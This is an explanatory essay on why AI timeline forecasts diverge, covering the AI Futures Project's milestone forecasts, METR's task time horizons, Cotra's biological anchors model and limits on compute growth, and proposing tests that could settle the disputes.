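# Why AI timeline forecasters and scaling-trend forecasters disagree, and which tests could settle it

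## The two kinds of forecast and how far apart they are

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. People make them in two ways. A timeline forecaster gives probabilities for the date of a named outcome, such as AI that can do all remote work. A scaling-trend forecaster extends measured curves, such as the computing power used in training or the length of tasks AI systems can finish, and bases conclusions mainly on where they lead. Both use much the same public data, yet in 2026 their dates for AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work still ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century.

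The AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, publishes dated forecasts several times a year. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, gave it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030.

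METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the best-known curve. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, runs AI models on the same tasks, and works out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the horizon at around 135 days for 2025, down from 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. The horizon grows about 6.5-fold in a year if it doubles every 135 days, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubles every 210 days. The curve alone doesn't predict when AI could replace a programmer, because someone still has to decide how long a horizon would be enough and whether METR's tasks resemble a programmer's job.

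Many forecasters make both kinds of forecast. Greenblatt was using METR's curve to revise his date for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work). The AI Futures Project at first set its Automated Coder date from METR's time horizons, then grew unhappy with them. It explained in August that nobody knows which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen. So the group added two more curves, one for coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it) and one for the revenue of the leading AI developer. All three curves gave similar dates. That is mildly reassuring, though the group chose the inputs itself and conceded that it might have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

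Working from trends doesn't commit a forecaster to an early date either. Ege Erdil, who worked on measuring such trends at the research institute Epoch AI, wrote *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Naam also works from curves in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, but he uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own work. He finds that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in extensions of METR's chart. Todd, by contrast, argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility because the drivers of recent progress would keep working through 2028. He now thinks his figures were too slow (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

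### What the curves measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Chips, electricity and money limit it. Effective compute also accounts for improvements in training methods. It is the compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. If a new method reaches a given level of performance with half the operations, a training run of 10²⁶ operations using that method counts as 2 × 10²⁶ of effective compute.

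The AI Futures Project points out that effective compute has no definite value until someone chooses the measure of capability used to judge "the same performance". The group also increasingly doubts that a single figure for training compute determines how capable a model is.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test problems that a model gets right. Scores are simple to collect but easy to misread. Todd admits he had not fully appreciated that, on a steady logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so a benchmark can measure little further progress once models get close to that limit. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd gives a best score of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

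The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is Epoch AI's way round this. It combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating the difficulty of each test together with the ability of each model, so that harder tests can carry the scale on when older ones fill up. The points have no natural unit, and forecasters have to tie them to something else. The AI Futures Project assumes a straight-line relation to the logarithm of effective compute. Write E for effective compute, E₀ for its value in August 2026, and g for the yearly growth in log E at that time. The group's conversion then comes to

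ECI = 161 + 15 × (log E − log E₀) / g

because the index stood at 161 and was rising by 15 points a year. Under this assumption every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, and a straight ECI line means steady exponential growth in effective compute. If the line bends upwards, progress is speeding up.

Unlike all of these, time horizon is measured in a unit people recognise, hours of skilled human work. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. Forecasters also quote an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

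### The forecasts in 2026

On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought the AI Futures Project's forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They focused on the "Superhuman AI Researcher", a milestone reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027. They also forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and so could automate all white-collar work.

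The newsletter writer Zvi accepted METR's findings but did not go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Larger panels had already given later dates before November. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting website Metaculus runs two questions on general AI, one with stricter criteria than the other. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the slowest change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI's effects on the economy and society to take decades, without naming a year.

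| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Outcome | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Zvi | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues | Aug 2026 | Automated Coder | Median Nov 2027 (10%: Jan 2027; 90%: Apr 2030) |
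| Halstead, in Lifland and colleagues | Aug 2026 | Automated Coder | Median Jan 2029 (10%: Jan 2027; 90%: Jan 2050) |
| Lifland, in Lifland and colleagues | Aug 2026 | Automated Coder | Median Jan 2030 (10%: Jun 2027; 90%: Oct 2070) |
| Metaculus | Jul 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Aug 2028 |
| Metaculus | Jul 2026 | "First general AI system" | Oct 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | AGI, as defined above | Median 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
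| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | AGI, as defined above | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Erdil | 2025 | Automation of remote work | Decades away |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | Large effects on economy and society | Over decades, no year given |

Some of these rows are out of date. An AI that replaces a company's researchers would presumably have to replace its programmers too, so Lifland and Halstead are very unlikely to still hold their August medians for the Automated Coder. The rows are worth keeping because they give whole distributions, unlike a phrase such as "probably in 2027".

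The forecasts also assume different conditions. Since August the AI Futures authors have forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government halt to the largest training runs next spring would not prove them wrong. The institute's medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its typical panellist considered 80% likely. Multiplying the panel's two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, although this method is only approximate for a panel. An unconditional median would therefore be later than the reported one.

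### Different outcomes and real disagreement

Much of the gap between the top and bottom of the table comes from forecasting different milestones, not from disagreement. The two Metaculus questions draw on the same community on the same day, yet their forecasts are four years apart. The stricter question requires abilities that the other does not, such as having a robot assemble a model car. In August, Kokotajlo forecast the Automated Coder for November 2027 and the Superhuman AI Researcher for about a year later, around the end of 2028. When the interviewer in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* asked why superhuman AI would come so soon, Lifland first asked which kind he meant, because the answer depends on the milestone.

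Public argument is usually less careful than that. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, and that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, sees a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. These are different events, and someone could accept either claim without the other. Lifland worries that humanity may no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Zvi quotes a complaint by an OpenAI employee that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

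The wording of a milestone can shift its date even when everybody has the same kind of AI in mind. For example, in 2023 Ajeya Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil debated when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people now do remotely. Much of the answer depends on the last few percent, which include jobs that stay with people for legal or personal reasons, so a forecaster can be right about the technology but wrong about the date by years.

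The gap between technical and economic outcomes is wider still. Someone can expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and also expect, with Narayanan and Kapoor, that offices and hospitals will take decades to reorganise around AI. The record so far suggests that technical progress can be fast without large economic effects. By Todd's account, most forecasters underestimated progress on mathematics and coding benchmarks over the past 18 months but were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment. So when a forecaster of automated coding argues with a forecaster of fast economic growth, they may not disagree about anything until they pick one outcome.

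Sometimes forecasts differ only in which statistic they report. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an intelligence explosion in 2027, and many readers took that year for the authors' central estimate. It was their mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. A long tail of late dates makes the median later than the mode, and AI timeline distributions nearly always have such a tail.

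Even without all that, a large disagreement remains. The August forecasts for the Automated Coder are the closest thing the field has to a controlled comparison, because three colleagues used the same definition, the same model and the same condition. They agreed that it could happen very soon, with 10% dates within five months of each other. They disagreed about how long it might take if it did not, with medians 26 months apart and 90% dates 40 years apart.

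The gap between groups is wider. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a roughly even chance of arriving before 2028, around two decades ahead of the Forecasting Research Institute's medians for AGI. One would expect TED-AI to come later, because it looks at least as demanding. It has to match top experts, while the institute asks for better than the 90th percentile, though the institute says "every" occupation and AI Futures says "virtually all" tasks. The institute's panel answered before METR's November study and did not assume full speed, and both differences would make its dates later. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after that study. If the panel moved by as much, its medians would still lie in the 2040s. The definitions cannot explain the remaining gap, which is the part of the dispute that a test could help settle.

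### The disputed regime

The curves cover years in which people did most of the research that improved AI. Forecasters disagree most about the period when AI does most of it. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, each improvement may speed up the next, and the curves may bend upwards. If research depends mainly on things that do not speed up with it, such as the supply of chips or the time that large experiments take, the curves may keep their old slopes or even flatten. More data from before the change will not settle this, because forecasters disagree about whether that data will still apply.

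METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the November study, tried to detect the change as it began, through an 11-week examination of the company. Its main figure, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on the company's in-house version of the ECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

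The same study also supports a more cautious reading. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the estimate also rests on tasks with clear answers. Whether the trend appears to bend depends on which models one can see. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only public models could argue for a single jump in 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

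How forecasters treat the feedback from automation also changes the date considerably. In November, Lifland and colleagues extended several trends without letting automation speed them up, and most of the resulting dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher fell between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, which includes further automation, gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched their reading of METR's estimate. Part of the difference came from a higher starting level of research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The median moved later when they also required the runs to match a slower pace in May.

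A test would be more useful before AI does most of the research. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause before a Superhuman AI Researcher exists, and a result that came afterwards would be too late to inform that decision. Outsiders may also have access to less evidence as time goes on. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and much of what the researchers did see had several plausible interpretations. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones wrote that the report "is missing too much".

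When evidence is that open to interpretation, it helps to have predictions on record first. In August, the AI Futures team published a working model with their own settings. Even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. They later drew that 1.7 figure from METR's study. With their prediction on record, they could not claim to have expected the result, and had to start looking for what was wrong with the model.

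## How compute growth becomes a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known attempt to turn growth in computing power into a date. She was forecasting transformative AI, which the research group Convergence Analysis loosely defines as AI capable of changing society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In her method, known as "biological anchors", Cotra estimated the compute needed to train such a system, projected how much a developer could afford in each future year, and looked for the year when that would be enough.

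### The calculation

Nobody had trained a transformative system, so Cotra based her estimates of the required compute on biology. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. The highest is all the computation that animal brains have performed during evolution. The estimates in between are for training neural networks. Some of these networks compute about as much as a brain does, and they need more training if they have to plan for longer tasks. Another has as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes. She assumed that better algorithms would keep lowering each requirement, down to a limit. The table gives her medians in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

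| Anchor | Needed with 2020 methods | Halves every | Lowest level, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ |
| Brain-like network, short tasks | 10³¹ | 3 years | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome-sized network | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Brain-like network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Brain-like network, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10³⁶ |

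Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution. She also left some probability that no amount of compute would be enough, as *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains. To estimate the supply of compute, she projected how much a company would spend on a training run and how many operations a dollar would buy. Under these projections, affordable compute grows exponentially until the cost becomes large relative to the world economy.

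A stripped-down version shows how a date comes out. Let R be the compute required with 2020 methods, C the compute of the largest training run in 2020, and g the yearly growth factor of effective compute. The wait in years is

t = log(R / C) / log g

GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. On the medium-task anchor, effective compute has to grow about 300-billion-fold from there. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten). At that rate, the growth takes just under 21 years, which gives 2041. Her full model had a later median, about 2053, because spending can't keep growing at the same pace for decades and because the model gives some weight to anchors that require much more compute.

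Cotra soon moved her own forecast earlier. According to Convergence Analysis, by 2022 she put the chance of transformative AI at 35% by 2036 and 50% by 2040. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

### Keeping the model and changing the numbers

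Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project recalled in a forum comment that he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changed each parameter to what he thought was more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. He was writing from memory, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast on record. In other comments on the report, he said he thought the compute requirement should be substantially lower and might fall faster than Cotra projected.

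Another commenter objected that if the same spreadsheet can give 2030 as easily as 2050, forecasters must start with an intuition and then choose parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, but he accepted that they are still central.

Most of the growth rates can now be checked. Alexander, who also helped write *AI 2027*, did this on Astral Codex Ten, using Epoch AI figures that the analyst John Crox had compared with the model. He found that Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly compute would get cheaper, so she more or less predicted the data-centre boom. She ignored the length of training runs, which has also increased. Her large mistake was on algorithmic progress, where she expected methods to become about 30% more efficient each year and Epoch estimates 200%. With the smaller errors also corrected, effective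 compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Using that rate in the simple formula moves its date from 2041 to 2031.

Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this parameter. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a 2012 classifier. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress in her forecast because researchers can optimize directly for an image benchmark, but nobody could yet do that for training a transformative system.

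That caution explains only part of the miss, because halving the compute needed every 16 months is an efficiency gain of only 68% a year, far below 200%. Alexander attributes the gap to matching AlexNet being an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains. He says measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

Cotra also capped how much better algorithms could cut the compute requirement. On the medium-task anchor, the cap was a factor of 1,000, which methods improving threefold a year would reach in a little over six years. With both growth rates corrected, the simple formula gives 2031 without the cap and 2035 with it.

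The 200% figure is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues against Epoch's claim that training efficiency improves exponentially. It attributes many of the gains to tuning for particular hardware or model sizes, which always has a limit, and others to better data or to changes that "efficiency" doesn't really describe. If this is right, Cotra's number was less wrong than it looks, but her model left out some of what has been driving progress.

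Alexander concludes that correcting two parameters would have made Cotra's forecast look prescient. He cites Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. He writes that it gives 2030 with Epoch's growth rates. *Takeoff Speeds Update*, a detailed reworking of Davidson's model, suggests that growth rates alone have a smaller effect, moving full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To arrive at about 2030, the update also assumes that systems from late 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure its author admits is hard to ground empirically. That assumption lowers the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. An early date therefore still depends on a low estimate of the compute required, which nobody can verify before full automation is achieved.

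Cotra's stated uncertainty was too narrow as well. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median in a typical forecast today. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that this was probably because the model used single values for algorithmic progress and compute prices when it should have used distributions that change over time.

### Rejecting the anchors

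Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the method in 2021. He didn't think anyone could infer how much compute an AI needs from the computation in brains or in evolution, and he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation obsolete. On this view, better parameters wouldn't improve the forecast, because the model estimates when compute will reach an arbitrary level.

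*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, written in reply to the 2026 retrospective, explains why averaging several anchors may not help. If five rough guesses are each off by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and their product is off by only a factor of four to five. But this requires each guess to have some connection with the truth. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor took place in tiny worms called nematodes, and it is hard to see why their nervous systems should bear on how much compute it takes to train an AI.

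Alexander finds that this hardly affects the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Keeping only the anchor based on a brain-like network that plans over hours to days gives nearly the same estimates. The *Half-Defence* reply compares this to an economist who forecasts ordinary growth but includes the return of Christ at one end of the range and the arrival of aliens at the other. The extremes might cancel out, but a government would have good reason to doubt the middle of the forecast too.

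Kokotajlo's defence of the framework is better, I think one has to say, than the defence of the anchors.

Kokotajlo argued that anyone can use Cotra's model, whatever they believe holds AI back. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck, for instance, can put much more probability on very high compute requirements. The model's arithmetic still works, but the compute requirements no longer come from biology. Kokotajlo's later work replaced Cotra's biological anchors with his own estimates of the compute AGI would need, so the resulting date is only as reliable as those estimates.

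Yudkowsky's prediction of a new approach is harder to score. Astral Codex Ten finds no such shift as of 2026, but credits him with a sound argument for dates before 2050, which was that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something else in the meantime. The *Half-Defence* reply argues that test-time compute, letting a model work longer on each answer, is the kind of change he had in mind. It cites an estimate that GPT-5 took only two to three times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the last. A commenter there defended Cotra by arguing that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. Nobody had agreed in 2021 on what would count as a new approach, so both sides can claim to be right.

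A slowdown in compute growth would make the dispute about anchors more important. If the estimated compute requirement is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by about three years when effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and by more than five years when it grows 3.6-fold a year.

### How long compute can keep growing

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). The leading companies have grown faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, about fourfold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* page gave a slightly lower figure for worldwide growth, 2.6-fold in a year, but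 that figure is for 8-bit computing, so the difference may come from the unit rather than a slowdown.

Forecasts of compute have held up fairly well, sometimes by luck. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of compute would grow 2.25-fold a year from 10 million H100-equivalents, which implies about 22 million at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that the stock was 20 million at that date, after tripling during the year. By those estimates, the forecast's starting figure was too high and its growth rate too low, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

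Money is one limit on further growth. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI expects total AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had perhaps 15–20% of the industry's compute at the end of 2025, can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, fourfold growth would require AI investment to more than double every year, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

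Chip production is another limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, more than processor dies, as the bottlenecks in 2025. Manufacturers can expand both, and AI can take factory capacity from other products, but AI's share of that capacity can't rise above 100%. Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the number of machines that print the most advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year. If AI's share of production stopped rising, compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year, assuming 20% more machines and the 35% yearly improvement in chips that AI 2027 assumed.

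Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes 700 of these machines by 2031, which implies a higher figure. If half their capacity goes to AI, they could make enough chips between 2026 and 2031 to draw 390–430 gigawatts. The world's stock of AI chips drew about 22 gigawatts at the end of 2025, assuming OpenAI's ratio of power to computing. If chips also become more efficient, compute could grow roughly 2.2-fold a year. Both calculations are crude, and both give growth rates well below the present one.

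Construction takes longer as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that it takes about half a year to buy chips, one to two years to build a data centre, two to three to build a very large power plant, and four to five to build a new cutting-edge chip factory. Investors also want to see returns before committing to the next step. The article estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Companies can sometimes build faster than such estimates suggest. For example, xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

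The simple formula shows roughly how much a slowdown would delay the date. If physical compute grows only 1.6-fold a year from 2028 but algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the date on the medium-task anchor moves from 2031 to about 2033. If algorithmic progress also slows, to 1.7-fold a year, because researchers have less compute for experiments, the date moves to about 2035. On the long-task anchor, slowing both moves the date from about 2035 to 2043. Two forecasters who agree about chip supply can therefore still disagree about how much it affects the date.

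### The case for slowing and a test by 2028

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects extra compute to achieve less even if companies keep buying it. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he notes that a language model's prediction error falls with training compute raised to a power of only about −0.05. Halving the error therefore takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute. He thinks gains from pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, are already slowing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks with checkable answers, had room in early 2026 for perhaps two more tenfold increases in compute. Running models for longer on each task gets expensive quickly. Overall, he expects compute growth to become about half as important to AI progress, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

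Ord doesn't rule out new ways of using compute that would restart the trend, and some evidence from 2026 goes against him. Anthropic's Mythos seemed to bring six months of progress in three. Wiblin suspects this was because Anthropic had pretrained a much larger model, rumoured to be about five times the size of its predecessor. If so, scaling up pretraining still improves models. Progress then returned to its earlier pace, which is consistent with a one-off gain from size, but two models released months apart are weak evidence.

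Epoch AI provides most of the evidence for continued growth, but its view only partly conflicts with Ord's. It expects the leading companies to keep expanding rapidly for a few years and then slow down unless the economy changes. Progress would continue even then, in its view, because flat investment would still add chips, and the chips would keep improving. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic and forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. These forecasts concern how much compute companies will have, while Ord's mainly concerns what they will gain from it, so a test has to measure the two separately.

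The main test of compute supply is the world's stock at the end of 2027. Two years of threefold annual growth from 20 million H100-equivalents would bring it to about 180 million, while 2.2-fold annual growth would bring it to just under 100 million. A stock near 180 million, along with plans to at least double AI investment in 2028, would favour continued growth, while a stock near 100 million would mean that the slowdown had begun. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own compute would be a poor guide, because they could keep quadrupling it past 2028 by taking a larger share of the world's stock.

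Testing Ord's claim requires a measure of capability at a fixed cost per task, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index with a cap on the amount spent running each model. He warns that scores on benchmarks that ignore cost may keep rising as developers pay for longer runs. If the leading companies' compute still grows about fourfold in 2027 and capped scores rise as fast as they did in 2025 and 2026, his forecast of appreciable slowing looks wrong for that year. If the capped scores clearly slow despite that growth in compute, his forecast has strong support. AI could also speed up research enough to hide a weaker effect of compute, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to allow for this.

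## How a task-length trend becomes a date

Cotra's method relied on an estimate of how much compute a transformative system would need, and nobody could check that estimate in advance. A forecaster who uses METR's time horizons instead asks what length of task an AI must be able to complete before it could do a given job. METR measures the current horizon, and results from past models show how fast it has grown. The forecaster must still choose the threshold, the future growth rate and the shape of the curve, and forecasters can choose very differently.

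### From timed work to a horizon

METR described its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and expanded the task set to 228 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful human runs. When METR has no successful human run, a researcher usually estimates the length.

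Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon depends on both:

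80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The model's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, and the two horizons together correspond to a β of about 0.6.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks METR has at that length. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where the best models' horizons fell in 2025. METR's error bars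 are usually about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the most capable models.

### From a horizon to a date

Once a forecaster has a threshold and a doubling time, the date follows from one formula:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of times the horizon has to double. Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, is a convenient starting point. Reaching a working month of 167 hours, about 14 times as long, takes 3.8 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 statistical re-analysis, uses a much higher threshold of 125 years as the AI Futures Project's requirement for an Automated Coder. Counted as working years, that takes 14.3 doublings.

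| Threshold, at 50% success | Doublings | 89 days each | 131 days each | 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | Late 2027 | Autumn 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 125 work-years (250,000 hours) | 14.3 | Summer 2029 | Spring 2031 | Autumn 2033 |

*Time Horizon 1.1* reports doubling times of 196 days for the leading models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. The longest period averages out more noise, but it includes GPT-2, which could only do tasks that take people a few seconds. The shortest period is the one to use if progress sped up in 2024, though it contains few models. METR's confidence interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, and that range alone moves the projected date for work-year-long tasks from spring 2028 to spring 2029.

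The choice of tasks also affects the slope. With its earlier set of 170 tasks, METR measured a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new set lowered the horizons of the GPT-4 models and raised those of recent ones, which shortened the doubling time to 131 days and moved the projected date of a work-year horizon about eight months earlier. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It calculated these figures before March 2026, when it corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The corrected trend is therefore probably a little slower.

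Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, gets a later date from the long trend. Writing for METR (2026) in January, he put the one-month horizon in 2030, while the table puts it in early 2028 with almost the same doubling time. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6, whereas Kwa extends the line through all the models since 2019, which runs well below Opus 4.6. The 2028 date requires only that growth return to its old rate, while the 2030 date requires horizons to return to the old line, which would take about two years with hardly any growth.

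Errors in the current horizon have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. That is 0.7 of a doubling, which delays the date by about three months at one doubling every 131 days. METR's rough attempt to correct for noise in the task lengths lowered the same horizon by 25–40%, a delay of two to three months.

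A mistake that affects only the long tasks would be worse, because it would also change the trend's slope. METR has measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and has estimated the rest. Kwa passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if those estimates are systematically too high or too low.

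### Raising the success rate

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so many forecasters require 80%. On METR's chart, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. Getting from 3 hours to 16 takes 2.4 doublings, so requiring 80% makes each date in the table later by about 7, 10 or 16 months, depending on the doubling time. The gap between the two horizons may be larger, since 16 hours is a lower bound. For Opus 4.6, the gap was 3.4 doublings.

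Part of that gap comes from the way METR fits the curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were strictly better. It would therefore be unwise to rely much on a small difference between two models' horizons.

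The re-analysis also found that "80% success" can mean success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a task picked at random from all those of that length. The second meaning gives a shorter horizon because some tasks are far harder than their length suggests. In the re-analysis, a task one standard deviation harder than average was as difficult for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long. For the model Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was 110 minutes under the first meaning, 5 minutes under the second and 42 minutes in METR's own figures. A forecasting question about an 80% horizon is therefore ambiguous unless it names the fitting method as well as the percentage.

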